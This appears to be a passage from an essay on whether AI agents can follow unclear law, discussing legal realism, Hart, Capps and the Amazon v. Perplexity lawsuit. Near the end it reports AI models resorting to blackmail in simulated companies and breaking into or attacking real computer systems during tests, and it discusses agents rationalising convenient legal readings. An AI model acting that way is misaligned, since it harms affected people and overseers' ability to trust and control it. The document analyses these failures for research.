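Two of the answers can therefore assume what the realists denied. A duty to obey does so when it extends beyond clear law, and interpretive method does so when developers treat its results as the law's one correct meaning. O'Keefe and colleagues largely avoid the problem by giving priority to core laws and having the agent predict what a court would decide. This is reasonable, but it changes the instruction from "do nothing illegal", which requires a fact about legality in every case, to "do nothing that a court would probably condemn", which requires only some settled law and reliable estimates of how courts would rule.

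The weaker kinds of determinacy also have difficulties, since agreement about the meaning of words may not be agreement about the law. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier faced a longer sentence if he had "physically restrained" his victim. Pruss and Allen recount that Judge Newsom repeatedly asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Their answers consistently defined it as requiring some kind of tangible force, which matched the dictionaries and Newsom's own intuition. The longer sentence still stood, because the court had read the phrase more broadly in earlier decisions.

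It is also unclear who counts as a competent reader. If the three dissenters in *Van Buren* were competent, competent readers disagreed about the statute. Someone could defend the claim that competent readers agree by calling the dissenters incompetent, but the only evidence for that would be that they reached the wrong answer. The claim would then depend on there being one right answer, which is the assumption it was supposed to replace.

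### Hart's reply to the rule skeptics

Settlement looks like the safest of the four, because even the most sceptical realist accepted it. H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that someone who doubts that legal rules exist cannot consistently accept settlement. Judges have power over other people only because rules establish who is a judge, which disputes judges may hear and whether their orders bind the parties. Somebody who claims that the law consists entirely of court decisions, and that there are no legal rules, therefore assumes some rules by accepting that there are courts.

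Hart also denied that the law is whatever courts say it is. He imagined a game with an official scorer whose rulings are final. The players still judge their own play by a scoring rule, and the scorer is supposed to apply the same rule. A ruling that misapplies the rule is still wrong, even though it stands. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

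Leiter defends the realists against this argument because he thinks Hart refuted a claim about the concept of law that they had mostly not made. They claimed that legal sources underdetermine judges' decisions. To make that claim, they needed a way to tell valid sources from invalid ones, so they relied on something close to Hart's own picture. Llewellyn's paired canons, for example, are a problem only because courts accept both canons in a pair.

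This defence of the realists is convincing, and it narrows the dispute considerably. Hart agreed that judges have discretion when it is unclear how a rule applies. He traced this mostly to the limits of language, while the realists found discretion wherever accepted ways of reading the law conflict, even when the words are plain. They differed about how much of the law leaves room for discretion, which an argument about concepts cannot settle.

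Hart's reply still shows that an agent needs fairly definite rules about which court counts if it is to leave unclear law to the courts. Inside one country these rules are usually clear enough, but an AI agent may act in several countries at once. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might apply, including where the system operates and where its servers, its developer, its user and the people it affects are located. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies. If a customer in Ohio uses an agent on a server in Ireland to buy from a shop in Germany, courts in all three places might be able to rule on the same legal question, and they might rule differently.

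Courts sometimes decide how far their own authority extends. Hart admitted that when they succeed, it may be because people accept the decision afterwards, not because an earlier rule clearly gave them the power. Settlement therefore requires people to agree on one point, which is what body can settle the question.

The agent must also be able to understand the ruling. An order to pay $5,000 is rarely hard to understand, but the reasons for it can be, because lawyers will use them to argue about the next case. In *Bostock* the Supreme Court settled a dispute about employees who had been fired, and said that it was deciding only that question and not addressing bathrooms. By the end of 2022, two federal appeals courts had reached opposite results about transgender pupils and school bathrooms, partly because they disagreed about how far the reasoning in *Bostock* extended.

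### Whether the law ever runs out

The realists may have been wrong about the strongest kind of determinacy. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends the formalist view that American law directs the judge to one outcome in all or nearly all cases. He does not extend this claim to scheduling or the choice of remedy. Unlike Dworkin, he does not argue that moral principles help determine what the law is, and he accepts that law is ultimately a social practice.

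The question has practical consequences. For forty years, American courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), reasoning in part that every statute has a "single, best meaning" for a court to find. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that Congress's instructions sometimes do not settle an issue, and that resolving it is then more a question of policy than of law.

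Most legal scholars agree with Kagan on this point. When Sonia Sotomayor told the Senate that the law compels conclusions even in hard cases, one law professor wrote that she was either lying under oath or intellectually unqualified to be a justice. Capps's more confident claim is that such critics have not answered the difficult questions about law, language and value that determine whether the law runs out.

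He considers the features that supposedly leave some cases without a legal answer, which include vagueness, ambiguity, silence, contradiction and tests that require a judge to balance several factors. When two legal rules conflict, American law has priority rules that limit or cancel one of them. For vague terms and balancing tests, he draws on epistemicism, the philosophical view that a vague word has an exact boundary even though nobody can find it. On this view, a delay in reviewing a trustee stops being reasonable at a precise point, and judges disagree because they do not know where that point is.

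An answer that nobody can find would be little use to an agent. Capps anticipates part of this problem by requiring the law both to determine the outcome and to guide a competent judge to it. He contrasts being told to pick any number from one to twenty, where no choice is correct, with being told to guess which number a random generator has selected, where one choice is correct but the instruction doesn't direct you to it.

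The hidden boundary of a vague word looks uncomfortably like the generator's number, but a judge has evidence about what is reasonable and none about a random number. Capps suggests something similar about prison sentences, that the law may require a judge to aim for the best length even if she cannot hope to hit it exactly.

If Capps is right, a duty to obey the law has definite content in nearly every case, including the login case. A very capable AI system might estimate that content better than any lawyer. This would answer the realists in principle, but when good lawyers disagree, a developer would still need a way to tell which of them is right.

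### Law and the developer's own document

Those who want AI to follow the law can reply to the realists more simply that the alternatives have the same defect. Kolt and colleagues observe that every set of rules in ordinary language is ambiguous and indeterminate, including the rules that AI developers write. The experiments on Anthropic's original constitution support this. A developer that gives up on law because of the realists' objections will still have to write its instructions in words, and Llewellyn could have made the same complaints about those instructions.

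Law should therefore be compared with the documents that developers would use in its place. Kolt and colleagues think law is better placed because courts test legal rules in real disputes and the decisions accumulate. Developers' documents have usually been short. A principle such as "uphold fairness" came with only a few brief examples, and Anthropic's original constitution gave little guidance on which of its values should prevail when they conflicted. The difference has become smaller. Anthropic's revised constitution of 2026 tries to deal with such conflicts, and the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command".

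Law's advantage depends on the kind of determinacy. Neither law nor a developer's document is likely to provide one right answer for every case, since no author can foresee everything. But a developer is better placed than a legislature to produce agreement on how a rule applies, because it can redraft the rule until different models apply it in the same way. It also doesn't have to keep a vague phrase that a legislature chose because nothing clearer would have passed.

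The developer can also estimate some odds better than a lawyer can. It can run its model thousands of times on the same imaginary case and measure how often the agent would log in, which lawyers cannot do with judges. But the result predicts only the agent's behaviour, not whether a court, the shop or anybody else would find that behaviour acceptable.

A developer can settle a disputed question in an afternoon, while a court may take years. But the developer is interpreting its own rules in a dispute that affects its own product, and the shop has no right to take part. In court, the shop can present its case to a judge who has no stake in the result, and it can usually appeal the decision.

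This is the best argument for law over a developer's own document, and it depends little on how many outcomes the law fixes in advance. A developer's rule about terms of use could be much clearer than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and still be unfair to shops, which had no part in writing it. People who prefer law for this reason can accept most of the realists' claims about legal rules, but they have to show that affected people can get a hearing. That is doubtful if the agent acts on a forecast and nobody sues.

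In practice, developers use both. Kolt and colleagues note that model specifications already require AI systems to comply with applicable law. That requirement is no clearer than the law it refers to, unless the developer adds something more specific.

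## How an agent should act when the law is unsettled

A developer could give an agent a rule for what to do when it can't find a settled legal answer. People in regulated jobs follow such rules all the time. Under the rule, the agent might refuse to act, ask a lawyer, ask its principal, or go ahead on a reading of the law it holds in good faith. Each option puts the burden of the uncertainty on a different person.

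A real lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity now closely resembles the example of the agent at the login page. Two federal courts have ruled in the case, but most of the question is still open.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user, including inside the user's Amazon account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and allow them only into the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that it had covertly entered customers' accounts and disguised automated activity as human browsing (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition.

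On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in northern California, granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence, in a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer cannot authorize an agent that the site has excluded.

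The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). It threw the order out on 4 August.

The appeals judges asked who had accessed Amazon's computers and did not decide whether that access was authorized. The hacking statute punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, and *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the panel applied that word to Perplexity's Comet browser. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. Its assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about what to do next. As the panel understood it, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so it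 held that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, with help from an assistant that is "a tool, not a person".

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. On Amazon's reading, customers might have committed a crime by having an agent shop for them.

Neither court thought the answer was obvious. Chesney had called it a close question, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The appeals panel wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

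For nearly five months, an instruction to follow the courts would have been hard to apply. The only judicial reading of the statute on these facts was that such access was probably illegal, but the order based on that reading was not in effect. An agent that obeyed court orders would have kept shopping throughout, while one that followed the best available judicial reasoning would have stopped in March and started again in August.

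The August ruling is also narrow. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. The panel also left open claims under other laws and noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that ran on, and logged in from, its developer's servers, even if the agent bought the same goods for the same customer.

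The ruling helps a law-following AI (LFAI) even less than it helps Comet. Under O'Keefe's original definition, an LFAI treats legal rules as applying to it just as they would to a person. The panel ruled for Perplexity partly because the assistant is not a person, so an LFAI that fits this definition cannot rely on that reason. It would have to work out whether a human assistant who used the customer's password against the shop's wishes would be breaking the law, a question the panel did not need to decide.

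Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends on a description of how Comet works, so a new finding of fact could undo it without any change in the law, as Frank would have expected.

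Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its shop that September. Customers who sent Muse there saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. According to Constantin, both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

### Setting a threshold

An LFAI has to determine whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law", as O'Keefe and colleagues put it in their report on the 2025 workshop. The word "undue" implies that some risk is acceptable, so somebody has to decide how much.

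The simplest method compares the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an action is illegal, *H* the harm it does if it is illegal, and *L* the loss from refusing it if it is legal. Going ahead has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. The agent should refuse when the first is larger, which happens when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

The table applies this rule to invented cases. The 36% is the chance that a panel would rule against the login agent in the earlier example of a court with 12 judges. In the hospital case, a patient has left written instructions refusing life support, and there is a 2% chance that a court would find the instructions invalid and rule that withdrawing treatment was an unlawful killing.

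| Action | Loss from a needless refusal | Harm if illegal | Refuse above | Chance it is illegal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to the shop | $10 | $15 | 40% | 36% | Logs in |
| Log in, with a higher estimate of the harm | $10 | $30 | 25% | 36% | Stays out |
| Withdraw life support, counting only the cost of a delay | $10,000 | $10 million | 0.1% | 2% | Waits |
| Withdraw life support, counting the patient's right to refuse it | $1 million | $10 million | 9% | 2% | Withdraws it |
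| Kill a rival, which would earn the principal $1 billion | $1 billion | $10 million | 99% | 98% | Kills |

The first two rows have the same statute and forecast and differ only in the value assigned to the harm. Hacking law does not specify how much an unwanted visit by a shopping agent harms a shop. Whoever sets that value decides whether the agent logs in, and that will probably be the agent's developer.

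The hospital rows show that refusing to act can itself break the law. If the document is valid, each further day of treatment violates the patient's right to refuse it, so waiting is 98% likely to wrong her. A rule against anything with more than a 1% chance of being illegal would forbid both withdrawing the treatment and continuing it. Refusal can also break the law in more ordinary cases. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an LFAI that learns in training that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuses a request from a man that it would have accepted from a woman. In some legal systems, that could be unlawful discrimination.

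The last row is a reason not to use this formula for grave crimes. If the reward were large enough, an agent following the formula would carry out a killing that is almost certainly illegal. Such an agent would still be a henchman, even though it considered the victim's interests. For murder and similar crimes, the developer should fix a very low threshold and ignore what the principal stands to gain. Weighing gains against harms makes more sense for laws like the ban on jaywalking, which O'Keefe and colleagues contrast with murder when they ask which laws an LFAI must follow.

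Small risks also add up. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being illegal, the chance that at least one is illegal is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The agent therefore needs a risk threshold for the whole task as well as for each action. Otherwise a principal could get a legally dubious task done by dividing it into small enough steps.

### Asking somebody

Most people would want a human to make the decision about life support. O'Keefe and colleagues expect LFAIs to consult lawyers in some situations, but the workshop report warns that consulting them on every legal question would make LFAIs far less efficient.

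How serious this is depends on the kind of question. Millions of shopping agents may face the same question about terms of use, so a developer could pay for one careful legal opinion and give it to all of them. Questions that depend on unusual facts, such as what a particular warrant covers, need a new answer each time. These questions also tend to matter more, which makes a delay easier to justify.

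Asking the principal, here the customer, is easier. She may know useful facts, such as whether the shop has ever objected to her agent, and she can accept a risk to herself, though not on the shop's behalf. The Ninth Circuit's decision gives the agent a stronger reason to ask her. If she is the one who accesses the site, any legal risk from that access may be hers too, and an agent that logs in without mentioning the question decides for her whether to take that risk. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's users stand legally if Perplexity itself is not liable.

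The agent could also ask the shop for permission, or at least identify itself and see whether the shop lets it in. If the shop then blocks it with a technical barrier, the agent is not authorised to enter under either reading of the statute. But this lets the shop decide, and the shop has its own interests. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which it designed to influence what customers buy. If agents always defer to the shop, customers may lose a service that the law would have allowed them.

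### A reading that suits the task

Going ahead on a good-faith reading avoids these delays but is easy to abuse. People also talk themselves into convenient interpretations of the law, but an AI agent can search for them much faster. Suppose each argument for logging in has a 30% chance of looking good enough, independently of the others. An agent that tries five arguments will find at least one that looks good enough 83% of the time, and an agent that tries 20 will almost always find one. The arguments need not be dishonest, since Llewellyn expected competent lawyers to find respectable authority for either side.

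A human adviser who reasons this way can lose her licence or reputation. The workshop report notes that an AI agent designed only to do what its principal wants would by default lack such incentives, including fear of prison.

A developer can still test for the problem by giving a model the question about terms of use twice with identical facts, once as the customer's agent and once as the shop's. If the model reads the statute narrowly for the customer and broadly for the shop, its client is influencing its interpretation. This test is hard to run on a human lawyer because she remembers her first answer.

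Another precaution is to have a second model interpret the law without being told which answer would let the agent finish its task. This works best when the legality of an action does not depend on its purpose. In *Van Buren*, the dissent thought the officer's purpose was the reason he had no right to search the database. A model that had not been told his purpose could not have applied that reading.

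Openness is some evidence of good faith, because an agent that believes its reading of the law is right has less reason to hide what it is doing. Secrecy does not prove bad faith, however. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser, but someone who thought access was lawful might still conceal an agent because Amazon would otherwise block it.

### One reading in every copy

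When many people interpret an unclear law for themselves, they make different mistakes, but copies of one model will usually make the same mistake. Suppose agents make a million decisions about the same legal question, and each reading of the law has a 60% chance of matching what the courts eventually decide. If each decision rests on an independent reading, the agents will almost certainly make between 398,000 and 402,000 errors. If they all use the same reading, there is a 60% chance of no errors and a 40% chance of a million.

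The expected number of errors is 400,000 in both cases, so the shared reading is just as accurate, but it is much riskier. A shop might cope if some customers' agents wrongly entered its site, but not if all of them did. In that case the harm from a million errors would be more than a million times the harm from one. A developer should therefore set the threshold by considering what happens if every copy acts the same way, because it is choosing a policy for all of them. The $15 price in the first row of the table might be right for one login but far too low for a million.

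Competition between developers reduces the risk somewhat. If five models had equal market shares, each had a 40% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all five would be wrong would be 0.4^5, or about 1%. The chance that most would be wrong would still be 32%. Real models probably share many mistakes, which would make both chances higher.

One advantage of a shared reading is that the developer can correct it for every copy at once. Independent readers would have to learn of a new ruling one by one, and some never would. But somebody has to notice the error first, and a common practice can come to look correct. The workshop report describes research in which mock jurors judging negligence gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and language models did the same. If copies of one model stopped taking a precaution,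 jurors and other models might come to regard leaving it out as reasonable.

### Laws that nobody expected everyone to obey

People also don't always obey the law, and lawmakers often rely on this. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an LFAI should obey every law perfectly. They cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt some rules without expecting anyone to enforce them fully. A broad rule is easier to draft and administer than one with every sensible exception, and officials can overlook harmless violations.

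Suppose a town bans stopping on a narrow shopping street, but traffic wardens have always tolerated two-minute deliveries. If AI agents dispatched all the vans and obeyed the ban strictly, the shops would run out of stock, which no legislator wanted. The workshop report describes a similar concern about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. If automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement, rules that officials rarely apply could have serious effects that the legislators never intended.

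Strict compliance has some merit even here, because it would show the town what its ban covers, and the council could then write an exception for deliveries. That would be more open than leaving the matter to the wardens, who may be harder on some drivers than others. But amending a law takes time, and agents acting for many people could run into thousands of such rules at once.

Unclear law is a bigger problem for an agent that must obey strictly. If the agent must never risk a violation, it has to treat every doubtful action as forbidden. It therefore has to follow the broadest reading of each statute that a competent lawyer could defend, even if a court would reject that reading.

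Private companies would gain from this too. Hardly anyone reads a website's terms of use, and Goldman worries that enforcing them would create many barriers to ordinary activities, because people would have to research whether they were allowed to use each service they visit. An AI agent can easily do that research. If it also obeyed every term it found, a shop could in effect make law for millions of agents by editing a web page, without having to show a court that the new term was enforceable.

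A less demanding standard could compare agents with people. The workshop report mentions a proposal to treat an AI system as acting unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who engage in the same kind of conduct. A developer could adapt this for minor rules by requiring its delivery agents to break parking laws no more often than careful drivers do. The comparison would not help with the login agent, because no one can count its violations until someone decides what the law forbids.

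### Where compliance fails

These problems matter more if agents often break the law because it is unclear. The published evidence suggests that other causes have mattered more so far. Most of the models tested on the laws of war refused to help with obvious violations. But some models in Anthropic's simulated companies resorted to blackmail even when told not to, so a clear prohibition evidently does not guarantee that a model will comply.

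Models' legal knowledge has also improved quickly. The workshop report notes that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. A high grade shows that a model can identify and argue about a legal problem, but not that it will act on its conclusion when doing so would prevent it from finishing a task.

In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests after discounting evidence that the systems were real. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had attacked a real software project in another test. It also reported that when researchers repeated the scenario, telling the model the target was real did not make attacks less frequent.

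Better canons of construction would have done little to prevent the conduct in either report, because neither depended on a fine point of hacking law. The first involved a mistaken view of the facts and a willingness to take risks while they were in doubt. The second is harder to explain as a factual mistake and looks more like a weak disposition to comply.

A researcher could find the cause of a failure by testing each step that leads to it. For the login agent, she could first describe the situation completely and ask the model whether entering the site would be legal. She could then ask it about the actual site, such as whether the shop has excluded automated visitors, and watch what the agent does. If it correctly answers that entry would be illegal, gets the facts right and enters anyway, its disposition is at fault. If experienced lawyers agree with one another but the model's legal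 answer differs from theirs, it has misunderstood the law. She has good reason to blame the law itself only if the lawyers also disagree. The model's answers may not reliably show what guided its behaviour, so she would need to repeat the test with different facts and wording.

Nobody can yet say how often each cause occurs, because the evidence is biased in both directions. Evaluators prefer cases of clear illegality because they can grade the answers, so they rarely find failures caused by unclear law. Courts mostly see disputes that both sides think they might win, so the Perplexity case makes unclear law look more common than it is. A better estimate would need a random sample of what agents do at work, with several lawyers independently classifying each action as legal, illegal or unclear.

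Even if unclear law causes only a small share of failures now, that share could rise as agents improve. Suppose agents fail 100 times in every million tasks, 60 times because they are only weakly disposed to comply, 30 because they get facts wrong, and 10 because the law is unclear. If developers eliminate nine-tenths of the first two kinds of failure, 19 failures remain, and unclear law causes more than half of them.
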